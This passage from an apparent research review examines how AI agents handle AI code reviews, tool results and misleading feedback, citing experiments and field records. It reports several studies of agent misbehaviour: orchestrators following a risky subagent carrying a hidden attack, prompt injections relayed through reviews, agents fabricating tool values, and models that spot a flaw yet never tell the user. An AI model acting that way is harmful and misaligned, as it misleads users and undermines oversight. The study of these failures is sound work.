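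From these outcomes they trained a monitor that uses signs of the agent's uncertainty to decide when to intervene. It could act during a run, or wait for the end and go back to an earlier step. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, scores improved by these numbers of percentage points, with the gain from going back first and the gain from acting during the run second:

| Kind of help | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
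|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with a copy of the environment | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model's next action | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Agent's own reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Advice with a note on past failures | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |

When the system could go back to an earlier step, the critic helped about as much as the stronger model did, which suggests that access to the facts can partly make up for a weaker reviewer. Advice based on past failures did better than either in every setting. It also used fewer tokens than the critic, about 3,600 per intervention on AppWorld compared with 6,300.

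All four kinds of help could do damage. On AppWorld runs that would have succeeded anyway, intervening at a random step lowered the average score, by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for a Qwen model. The wording of the critic's message may have contributed. It said that the agent's work "has been checked against the live app state" and instructed the agent to run the corrected step next. Asking the agent to defer in this way is appropriate only if the critic has checked properly.

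Li and colleagues limited the damage by capping the share of successful runs that the monitor could disturb, usually at 5% to 30%. Without a cap, the gains shrank in nine of 12 settings. The cap works like a low false-alarm rate in the formula.

In AppWorld runs that advice could have rescued, advice helped most around the middle, even though the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third. Li and colleagues tested this with the advice based on past failures, so the result may not hold for critics, but it suggests that a review requested only when the work looks finished can come too late.

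They also ran the agent again from the same steps without any message, to separate the effect of advice from that of another try. For Gemma on ALFWorld, going back with advice based on past failures gained 10.7 points, and 5.0 points remained after they subtracted the effect of running the steps again. Tanveer's comparison has no such control, so some of the 12 points gained with gpt-oss-20b could have come from giving Flash-Lite a second try at mostly wrong answers.

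## Experiments with false feedback and trusted sources

In the revision experiments, agents reacted to wrong reviews in opposite ways. Flash-Lite gave up a correct answer, 17, after a false critique, while the pipeline in *Precise but Uncoupled* kept 92% of the correct answers that its reviewer objected to. Neither result shows whether an agent gives a claim extra weight because it comes from a tool or a particular source.

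Most experiments on this question use simpler material than a review, such as a database record, a search result, a classifier's label or a hint from a user. None of these contains a critic's argument, so the results can only partly predict how an agent will treat a review.

### A false code in a tool result

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) is concerned with agents that save notes for later. An agent may guess that a customer is on the enterprise plan and write this down. Days later, a new session looks up the customer and receives the note as a tool result, with a record number and a timestamp. The guess now looks like a database entry, although nobody has checked it. A reviewer model's opinion can likewise look like an established fact when it is relayed word for word as a tool result.

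To test this, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a made-up item and asked for its colour code. The model could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or abstain if it didn't have enough basis to choose. Bronder had already written the earlier turns of each conversation, in which the user asks for a record, a tool returns it, and the assistant then makes a statement of its own. Depending on the condition, the item's code appeared in the record, in the assistant's statement or nowhere. The planted code was wrong in two-thirds of the trials, which the model had no way of knowing.

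| Where the code appeared | Wrong code adopted | Right code adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Assistant's earlier statement | 0 of 22 | 0 of 12 |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 |

This initially appears to strongly support the deference hypothesis, because the model abstained when the claim came from the assistant and often adopted it when it came from a tool. Four days later, Bronder repeated the two main conditions. The model adopted the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and in none of 24 with the assistant's statement, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

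The rate is much less stable. It halved between the two runs, and Bronder couldn't tell whether chance, the new item names or a change on Anthropic's side was the cause. It also varied by colour, and in the first run the model adopted a false SABLE in all eight trials but a false AMBER in two of eight. The figure of 14 out of 24 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often agents defer.

The "unchecked" label came in a wrapper of ten extra fields, including a warning that retrieval is not verification. The model adopted about as many wrong codes as it did with the plain record, but it abstained far more often when the code was right. The wrapper therefore had a drawback and no visible benefit, although 12 trials with right codes is a small sample and Bronder changed many things at once. The comparison was also between a short caution and a long one, because even the plain record listed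 its basis as "INFERRED" and the tool's description included a warning that its content was not verification.

A plainer signal can have a large effect. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave agents tool results with no usable value. Agents asserted a value the tool hadn't returned in up to 45.3% of cases when the result's status was "ok", but never when it was "error". However, a server can usually detect a failed call but can't detect an incorrect review.

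### The same claim as ordinary text

In Bronder's first two studies, the alternative to the tool result was weak, because the user had told the model to retrieve the record but had not told it to rely on anything the assistant had written. In the third study, the user told the model to inspect two records. A tool returned one, and the other appeared as ordinary text directly after the tool result in the same message. Only one of the records gave a code for the item, and that code was always wrong.

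The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the ordinary text did. It abstained in the other three. A claim therefore didn't need to come through a tool for the model to adopt it. A simpler explanation for all three studies is that the model used the sources the task instructions specified, which were only the tool result in the first two studies and both records in the third.

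This weakens the idea that the tool channel itself confers authority, but it doesn't prove that the two channels are equal. The ordinary text had already reached 100%, so the tool result could not score higher. The tool result might still have an advantage in a task where the model has some reason to doubt the claim.

If the simpler explanation is right, pasting a review into the conversation as text wouldn't make an agent more careful with it. An agent calls `review_code` to get a review for its task, so it has a reason to use the review whether it arrives as pasted text or as a tool result.

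Before these studies, Bronder had also run the task with a second tool that looked up the true code. The model called it in all 144 conversations and always gave the true code, so it adopted none of the 96 false ones. The lookup carried no penalty and was always right, and the prompt invited the model to use it. Other parts of the set-up differed too, so the run can't measure how much the tool reduced false adoptions. Still, the model checked even when it already had a record.

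Without that tool, adopting the code may have been reasonable, since nothing in the conversation contradicted it. An agent that receives a false finding about `sum_to` is in a better position because it has the code and can run it. Bronder's record is also very unlike a real review, because it is a single sentence with no argument to weigh. All of the results come from one model, one provider and one artificial task.

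### When wrong information is worse than none

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent with bad feedback does worse than the same agent with no feedback. In the main tests, agents could search a collection of encyclopaedia pages for up to eight steps before answering. The experimenters kept the prompt and tools the same and changed only what the tools returned: accurate text, no evidence, or paragraphs from the wrong pages.

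HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page. Its scores are also called F1, but here F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. The task in FEVER is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. A smaller test on school arithmetic used a calculator as the tool, and the misleading version shifted whole-number results by about 10%.

| Task | Model | Accurate | None | Misleading |
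|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER (% correct) | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Arithmetic (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, misleading feedback left the agent worse off than no feedback. The calculator provides the clearest evidence of deference, because a result that is 10% too high still looks plausible. The search tasks are harder to interpret. With misleading text, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it may often have kept looking for something better until it ran out. An agent that does this can score badly without believing anything false.

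Pages on the right topic but without the answer also hurt performance, and Qwen scored 9.5 on HotpotQA with them. When only the first search returned misleading text and later ones were accurate, its score recovered to 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it reached with accurate text throughout. One false finding in a code review is closer to this case, because the agent can go back to the code and get accurate information. A reviewer that repeats the same false claim in every round would be closer to the condition in which all the text was misleading.

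Sounding doubtful did not protect the agents, and Qwen's runs were more likely to fail when its first step contained more hedging. A reply such as "the reviewer may be right about this" is therefore poor evidence that an agent is treating a claim carefully.

A model uses search results and calculator outputs to produce an answer, whereas a review criticises an answer that already exists. The models are also old, so these losses may differ in size for current agents.

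### Following a classifier

A tool can also return another model's judgement, as a review tool does. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents access to a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents had to sort research papers into 40 subjects. They had each paper's title and abstract and could request a label from the network.

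With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the final answer matched the classifier's label 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. The agent made only one call in 83% of cases, although it could have asked for a score meant to flag papers the classifier had probably mislabelled. On a second collection, of encyclopaedia articles about computer science, the final answer matched the label 96% to 100% of the time.

Copying almost all of the classifier's labels nearly doubled the agent's accuracy. Wang and Vemuri divided the papers into three groups by how many of a paper's neighbours shared its subject. The classifier correctly labelled about 30%, 44% and 71% of the papers in these groups, while the agent without any tool correctly labelled about 16%, 20% and 42%. The agent seems to have deferred blindly to the classifier, though the prompt had also told it to consult its tools before answering.

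Wang and Vemuri argue that the deference hurt performance because an agent that could look up the neighbouring papers' subjects reached 81% in the third group, compared with the classifier's 71%. But the agent with the classifier did not have that lookup tool, so it could not have chosen the better source.

Agreement rose with model size, from 60% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen to 97% for 3 billion and 98% for 7 billion. All three are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger models. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a more capable agent will automatically be more sceptical.

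Deferring to the tool helped in this experiment because the tool had more information than the agent. Code reviewers often don't have that advantage. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, most reviewers could hardly tell wrong code from correct code, so an agent that copied their verdicts would have gained very little. A label is also easier to copy than a review. The agent had no draft of its own when it received the label, and the label contained no reasoning for the agent to criticize.

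### Bad advice from users

In the XY problem, which is common in technical support, someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, when the real problem is Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to the tasks in six existing benchmarks. For five of the benchmarks, the suggestions were written by a language model that was given the correct solution, and in some cases the same model was then tested on them. The suggestions were only hints, such as "I think the issue is in this file", so the agent could still solve the task properly.

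The table gives the relative change in each model's score after the bad advice:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −11.2% | −22.7% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro (larger code changes) | −16.2% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
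| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | −9.1% | −24.2% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −8.7% | −15.9% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |
| MCP-Atlas (tasks with many tools) | −6.0% | −20.6% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |

Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations. On Terminal-Bench, the share of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. One or two sentences were enough to mislead these models, which are much newer than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested.

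Wu and colleagues then had a judge model sort the passages in which agents went along with the advice. In 54% to 89% of them, depending on the model, the agent took the suggestion as fact. Only 2% to 10% appealed to the user's authority, with statements such as "I MUST obey the user". The low figure doesn't rule out deference to authority, because an agent might give a user's word extra weight without writing that down. But most of the passages fit a more ordinary explanation, which is that the suggestion sounded right and the agent did not check it.

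When Wu and colleagues instructed agents to follow the misleading suggestion every time, the agents still solved 50% to 61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because they ran tests and changed course. A general warning about bad advice reduced the losses on some benchmarks but made almost no difference on others.

In the customer service tasks, agents identified the flaw or the company rule against it in their private reasoning in 92% of runs on average, but the three Gemini models never told the user in 23% to 34% of those runs. An agent in a review loop might likewise recognise that a finding is false and act on it anyway, or silently drop it and leave the person thinking that everything is settled.

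A confident wrong diagnosis resembles a false finding more closely than a colour code does. The main difference is that the advice comes from the person the agent works for, whom models are trained to help. The advice also arrives before the agent has done any work to defend. And the model that wrote it usually had the right answer and misled deliberately, whereas a reviewer's mistakes are accidental.

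### Judging a written critique

*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to a real review. The meaning of a deictic word, such as "now" or "here", depends on the speaker's position. The experiment concerned the word "previous", which two models can understand differently if they see a piece of work at different stages.

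In one example, a patient's dose has gone from 15 mg to 20 mg, and a draft recommends raising it to 25 mg. The draft must also name the previous dose, which the patient should return to if side effects occur. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose in use just before the proposed change. But the patient's file contains the field "Previous Dose: 15mg", so a careless reader will choose 15 mg.

The tested model received the case, the draft and a grader's written criticism of the draft, and had to decide whether the grader was correct. Ekekezie wrote ten cases in three versions each and ran them on six models at several levels of reasoning effort, for 12,600 trials.

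| Draft | Grader's criticism | Wrong verdicts by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1,310 of 4,200 (31%) |
| Wrong | Right, with the underlying reason | 178 of 4,200 (4%) |
| Wrong | Right, without the underlying reason | 895 of 4,200 (21%) |

The models rejected a correct criticism more than 1,000 times, whereas a model that always deferred to the grader would have been wrong in every trial in the first row and in none in the other two. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 accepted every false criticism but also rejected 160 of 200 correct ones that came without the underlying reason. It generally favored whichever side matched the field in the patient's file. The models' explanations for their wrong verdicts also fit this pattern, so Ekekezie concludes that the main cause was matching the field rather than deference.

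That argument is stronger against blanket deference than against a mild tendency to side with the critic. In the first and third rows, relying on the field leads to the wrong verdict, and the criticisms have the same structure. Yet the models wrongly sided with the grader in 31% of trials and wrongly rejected its criticism in 21%. Deference could explain some of that gap, but so could differences in the texts.

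Ekekezie also removed four fields from the criticism, including an error category, a risk level and an assertion that the issue was a true error. Wrong rejections of correct criticisms without a reason fell from 895 to 681, while wrong acceptances of false criticisms fell only from 1,310 to 1,204. If the fields mainly made models defer, wrong acceptances should have fallen more. Ekekezie suspects that the fields distracted the models. For example, a model may reject a sound criticism because the category "hallucinations" doesn't fit, without checking whether the draft is wrong. In review tools that return structured findings, a badly chosen category could therefore lead a model to dismiss a real defect.

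Accuracy varied widely between models. Scores are averaged over correct and false criticisms, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 16% without reasoning and 94% at its highest reasoning setting, while Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 94% at every setting. A good enough model can therefore judge whether the draft or the criticism is right in this kind of disagreement.

The test still differs from a review loop in important ways. The prompt asked the model outright whether the grader was correct, a question that verbatim relay leaves out. The model had not written the draft and did not have to revise it. All ten cases also depend on a single word, and a model could have got every one right just by checking the draft against the field for the current value. Ekekezie wrote the cases with the help of two Claude models, one of which was also tested.

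### Whose name is on the claim

If the tool channel matters less than it seemed, the name attached to a claim might matter more. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered. The others were friends, human experts or other language models, and their unanimous answer was correct only half the time. Because there were only two options, following a wrong answer meant getting the question wrong. The table compares the share of wrong answers without any such information with the share when nine others all gave the wrong answer:

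| Questions | No other answers | Nine language models wrong | Nine experts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

The expert label had a large effect. On the factual questions, the other models' answers had little effect, even though nine of them agreed. Friends had about the same influence as language models. In a second experiment, the tested models saw one expert and one language model disagree. They seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time.

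Other work supports the point that the label matters. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models challenged false statements less often when they were attributed to a textbook rather than a friend. But which source a model trusts more can depend on how trust is measured. According to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models stated that they trusted human experts more than algorithms, yet they picked the algorithm more often when they had to choose which to rely on. Even on the task where algorithms had the smallest advantage, predicting heart disease, they picked the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%.

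Bajaj and Tiganj gave the models answers without reasons. From their results, it is reasonable to guess that a model would defer less to a review labeled as another language model's work than to one that appears to come from a senior engineer. But in a review, an explanation that is convincing or obviously wrong could easily outweigh the label.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied identity among agents that can do real damage. In its benchmark, TrustFork, an orchestrator agent assigns work to four subagents but can't change any files itself. One subagent has a risky goal, such as carrying out an attack hidden in a piece of software, while the other three work in the user's interest. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across 16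 combinations of model and agent software.

This result comes from a very different situation than Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, so it does not necessarily conflict with the weak influence of language models there. Their models could answer the questions alone, while an orchestrator has to get the work done through some subagent. The subagent that raises the objection also has the role closest to a reviewer's. The 72.0% therefore largely measures how often orchestrators failed to act on a warning, much like the pipeline that received a corrected answer and submitted the old one. It is also a high share of an uncommon event, as Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, out of nearly 28,000, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction.

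TrustFork has other results relevant to the effect of labels, which the 72.0% does not measure. Orchestrators could see labels showing which subagents supposedly belonged to their own model family. When Mao and colleagues reversed these labels, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%, and the share in which that response determined what happened rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the examples they print, however, the group of models behind the labels also changes, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

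When all four subagents had answered and one contradicted another, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% if it came after. Orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from the same model family, but in only 3.3% when it came from a different one. This second comparison favours cross-model review, although the two sets of tasks may have differed in other ways. A subagent's report is fairly close to a review in form, but it is usually about whether an action is safe, and it does not criticise a draft the orchestrator wrote.

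### Harmful instructions in a review

A review can also contain instructions unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a prompt injection that the reviewer model passes on from the code it reads. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) found that models obeyed malicious instructions far less often in a tool's output than in its description, which is further evidence that models don't give tool results special authority. Still, agents can also obey harmful instructions from a peer agent. In some TrustFork runs, orchestrators carried out a risky subagent's advice.

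To protect itself, an agent can check whether each instruction in a review concerns the work under review. This is more practical than ignoring every instruction, because a useful review contains many. For example, "Use `range(1, n + 1)`" is an instruction the agent should follow once it has confirmed the bug. But no defect in `sum_to` could justify deleting other files, changing permissions or sending data anywhere, however well the reviewer argues for it.

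## Records from teams and public repositories

A team that uses AI review in its daily work usually lacks the answer key or hidden tests that the experimenters have. It knows what the reviewers reported and what the authors changed, but it learns about an error that everyone missed only when something goes wrong.

### AI reviewers on GitHub

The largest record comes from GitHub, a site where programmers publish and maintain code. To change a project there, a developer or an agent opens a pull request, a proposal that others can comment on before someone merges it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) looked for pull requests with AI products as both author and reviewer. They used a version of CodAGE, Ghaleb's dataset of public GitHub events, that covers January 2024 to mid-April 2026.

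Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified products by the signatures they leave. For example, Claude Code can add a line that names Claude as co-author, and the review tool CodeRabbit posts from an account called `coderabbitai[bot]`. A branch name that begins with `codex/` was not enough, because any user can choose one. This rule accounts for nearly all of the 38% of candidates they excluded. That left 2.83 million pull requests by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with 4,773 in both groups. These counts are minimums because the method misses agents that leave no signature. Almost all of the AI-reviewed pull requests are recent, with about a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third.

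One product can use several models, and two products can use the same one, so some of the cross-product reviews may be a model reviewing its own work. GitHub's Copilot accounts for 80% of the same-product group.

Four products reviewed enough of both kinds of work for a comparison:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request by another product | Comments per pull request by the same product |
|---|---|---|
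| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Three of the four reviewers left 58% to 65% more comments on pull requests written by their own product. But the typical pull request got a similar number of comments whether or not it came from the reviewer's own product, and the gap comes mainly from a minority of same-product pull requests with very many comments. Same-product pull requests also differ from the others in project, programming language and size of change. Vaughan, in *AI Reviews AI*, nevertheless presents the gap as a bias by reviewers towards their own code. More comments could just as easily mean that reviewers are stricter with their own code, or that the code has more faults.

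Comment counts don't measure correctness either. Without its three false alarms, the invented review of `sum_to` would have had fewer comments and been more useful. CodeRabbit's labels have the same limitation. It labelled 35% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's, but nobody checked whether the suggestions were good.

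Cross-product reviews also arrived sooner, after a median of 1.2 minutes compared with 4.7 for same-product reviews. The difference probably reflects which products did the reviewing, because Copilot, which takes a median of 17.7 minutes, dominates the same-product group. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also had usable times for only 32% of the same-product pairs.

A better record would include what happened after each comment. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research in which developers accepted only a minority of CodeRabbit's suggestions. But acceptance is an imperfect measure, because a developer can ignore a real bug or accept a pointless change to get a pull request merged.

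### One developer's log

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, reports on five weeks of second reviews by other models. In this developer's workflow, Claude reviews a change, then Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini reviews the same diff. Claude checks each of the other model's findings against the code and discards the ones it considers false.

The log contains 597 reports by second models between 20 September and 27 October 2026. paddo matched 51 of them to a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of the 51, the other model reported at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29, paddo calls at least one of those bugs serious. In one case, Codex and Grok each noticed that the program counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. In another, a specially written file path let one user read another user's files.

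These bugs were worth finding, but we can't conclude from the log that finding them took a different model. paddo did not send the same changes to Claude for a second review. Fresh Claude sessions in Song's experiment often found different errors, so another Claude review would probably have found something too. Claude had also reviewed at medium effort, and a more thorough review might have caught more. Some of the bugs may also have come from the new commits made between the two reviews.

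paddo's answer is that Claude tends to repeat its mistakes. In tests on changes from a real codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. This suggests that a model can have a persistent blind spot when it writes code, but a handful of chosen examples can't show how often the same is true of its reviews. On another change, no model from any company passed.

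The 51 reviews also cover far fewer than 51 independent cases. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Each round of review on that pull request found more refund bugs, and paddo suspects that the previous round's fixes introduced some of them, so the loop may have caused some of the bugs it caught.

No independent reviewer judged the findings. Claude decided which bugs were real, a small model compiled the counts from the reports, and paddo spot-checked them. Claude judged about one in four of the second models' findings to be wrong, which gives a rough, unverified false-alarm rate. It could have accepted a plausible false finding, such as the overflow claim about `sum_to`, or rejected a real bug for the same reason it missed the bug the first time. A fairer test would send every change Claude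 has passed to both a new Claude session and another model, then have a person judge the findings without knowing which model wrote them.

### Anthropic's review of Claude Code

paddo was responding to an account by Anthropic's own developers. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, explains how the team handles a product whose code Claude writes about 90% of. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Once it exists, several agents search for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows. Open findings from either review block the merge, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. In paddo's reading, every reviewer in this process is Claude. If so, the votes can remove false alarms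 that only one agent raises but not mistakes that all the agents share.

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the team could merge much more code without undoing a larger share of it, but weak evidence about review, because the figures cover the whole process before and after a period of change, with no comparison group.

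Several other things could have lowered the share. The models may have written better code, or the team may have merged a larger proportion of small, safe changes. Automated tests, gradual releases and use by Anthropic's employees before public release all catch faults. The team also puts new features behind flags, switches that can turn off a faulty feature without a revert. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who interviewed the team, reports that it still reviewed critical changes manually. September's changes also had less time to cause trouble before the post appeared on 15 October, which could make the later figure too low unless the team allowed for it.

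The share of changes that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. If 50 of 1,000 changes merged in June were reverted, and 60 of 2,000 merged in September, the share would fall from 5% to 3%, a drop of 40%, while the number of reverts would rise by a fifth. The team uses reverts and incidents as a warning that it has cut human review too far. They suit that purpose, but they can't show which layer prevented a fault or whether a second company's model would have prevented more.

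Anthropic also sells a version of the review system, which it announced in March 2026 in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% with human reviewers to 54% with the new system. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect.

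That last figure depends on how many findings engineers marked, so it may not be as much better than paddo's one in four as it sounds. Anthropic's documentation describes optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each comment. If engineers rated 50 of 1,000 findings and marked eight as wrong, that would be 0.8% of all findings but 16% of those rated. Voting may also have removed many false alarms before an engineer saw them.

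The team's records contain one clear failure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Fifty rounds are possible because no person needs to read the findings between rounds. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, notes that an agent commonly picks up an issue from a reviewer and updates the pull request before its author returns. A rule that blocks merging until no objections remain could push such an agent to accept every finding. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the team's post, mentions the option of closing a finding with a reason instead of fixing it. An agent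 that had run `sum_to(100000)` could dismiss the overflow claim this way.

### Specialists and a coordinator at Cloudflare

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began with a simpler design, putting a diff into a rough prompt and asking a model to find bugs. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the results as a flood of vague suggestions, invented syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

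Cloudflare's current system starts up to seven reviewers, each covering its own subject, such as security, performance or documentation. They can read source files and search the codebase, and they return their findings as structured data. A coordinator agent then removes duplicates, judges how serious each issue is and posts a single comment. It can also block a merge. The engineer therefore receives a selection of the findings instead of each reviewer's verbatim output.

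By April 2026, Cloudflare had run the system on tens of thousands of merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. The company claims "impressive accuracy" at flagging real bugs, but neither the number of merge requests reviewed nor the number of comments is evidence of accuracy. The design also changed several things at once, so an improvement over the original prompt could come from the specialists, the coordinator, the extra computation, the access to more code or the mix of models, since Cloudflare can assign different models to different reviewers.

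Assembled, a customer support software company, uses cross-model review more directly. Its *Code review bottlenecks* explains that Codex and Claude Code each review a pull request in a separate sandbox before the system decides whether to approve it. The company began by automatically approving changes that only affected tests, where a mistake would do less damage. A team that starts with its safest changes should expect few problems, whether or not its reviewers are good.

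### What a second review costs

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes a controlled experiment, but it reports costs, which most field records lack. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues gave 116 programming puzzles to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's without running any code, and hidden tests scored the results. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) brought the study to a wider audience of engineering managers.

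| Writer and reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after | Fixed | Broken | Cost per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.19 → $0.44 | 39 → 112 |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.19 → $0.31 | 39 → 68 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.23 → $0.39 | 86 → 136 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.23 → $0.38 | 86 → 118 |

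Having Claude review Codex's solutions cost about $1.40 for each additional puzzle solved, and having Codex review them cost about $0.95. But Claude working alone solved more puzzles than any reviewed version of Codex's work, at about half the price of the best reviewed version. On these puzzles, someone who had the more capable model would have done better to have it write the code than review it, although Xiang told LeadDev that a more capable model should always do the reviewing.

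The reviewers wrote the final program themselves instead of sending back comments, so the experiment resembles a loop in which the primary agent accepts everything. This setup may exaggerate the harm from Codex's reviews of Claude, since an agent that kept control of its code could have refused some of the 13 bad rewrites. Not every fix involved reasoning about code; in one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test program from reading the solution.

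Anthropic's reviews of real changes cost $15 to $25 each and take about 20 minutes on average, ITPro reports. That price is roughly a hundred times the cost of a review in the experiment, but it pays for a team of agents to review a whole pull request, while the experiment used a single pass over a short program. Fifty full reviews of one pull request would cost a customer $750 to $1,250. The price doesn't account for the time people spend on false alarms or the savings when a review prevents an incident.

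### Comparing the records with the experiments

In the field records, as in the experiments, reviewers raise many false alarms. paddo has Claude check the findings, Anthropic's agents vote on them, and Cloudflare's coordinator filters them. All three added this screening to a working system, which is some evidence that the raw reviews were not good enough to act on. The fifty-round pull request is also consistent with how repeated review works, since each round gives the reviewer another chance to object.

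An experiment by the AI company Imbue supports the concern about acting on findings too readily. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third made the fixes. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, but the average score did not change significantly, and the fixing agent sometimes did more than a comment required and broke the code.

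The error rates are harder to compare because Song, paddo and Anthropic judged findings differently. Precision was about 30% in Song's experiment, about 75% in paddo's log and, if every unmarked finding was correct, over 99% at Anthropic. Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, paddo let Claude decide which findings were false, and Anthropic relied on engineers to mark mistakes. These differences could account for much of the gap.

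Recall can't be calculated from any of these records, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Most reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong code, and a field record would list those acceptances as clean reviews. Reverts would eventually expose some of them, but only where someone noticed the fault and undid the change instead of patching it. Selection bias adds to the problem, because projects on GitHub choose whether to install a review tool, and companies have more reason to publish a process that works than one that failed.

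## Tests of safer ways to pass on a review

Several teams in the field records check or filter a reviewer's findings, but none measured the effect of that step alone. Some experiments from 2026 come closer to measuring this. They change what the agent writes down before it reads criticism, which findings reach it, how a reviewer must defend its findings, or how much the agent trusts the source of the findings.

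### Recording the evidence before the criticism arrives

An agent that reads a complaint and only then considers how sure it was may already have been swayed. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested a simple precaution. Before the agent sees the user's reply, it writes a private Claim Checklist. Each entry has a claim about the work, the agent's confidence in it from 0 to 1, and the evidence, which can be a passing test or an admission that the agent hasn't checked. For the repaired `sum_to`, one entry might be:

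```text
Claim: the total is correct for large n.
Confidence: 0.95
Evidence: sum_to(100000) returned 5000050000.
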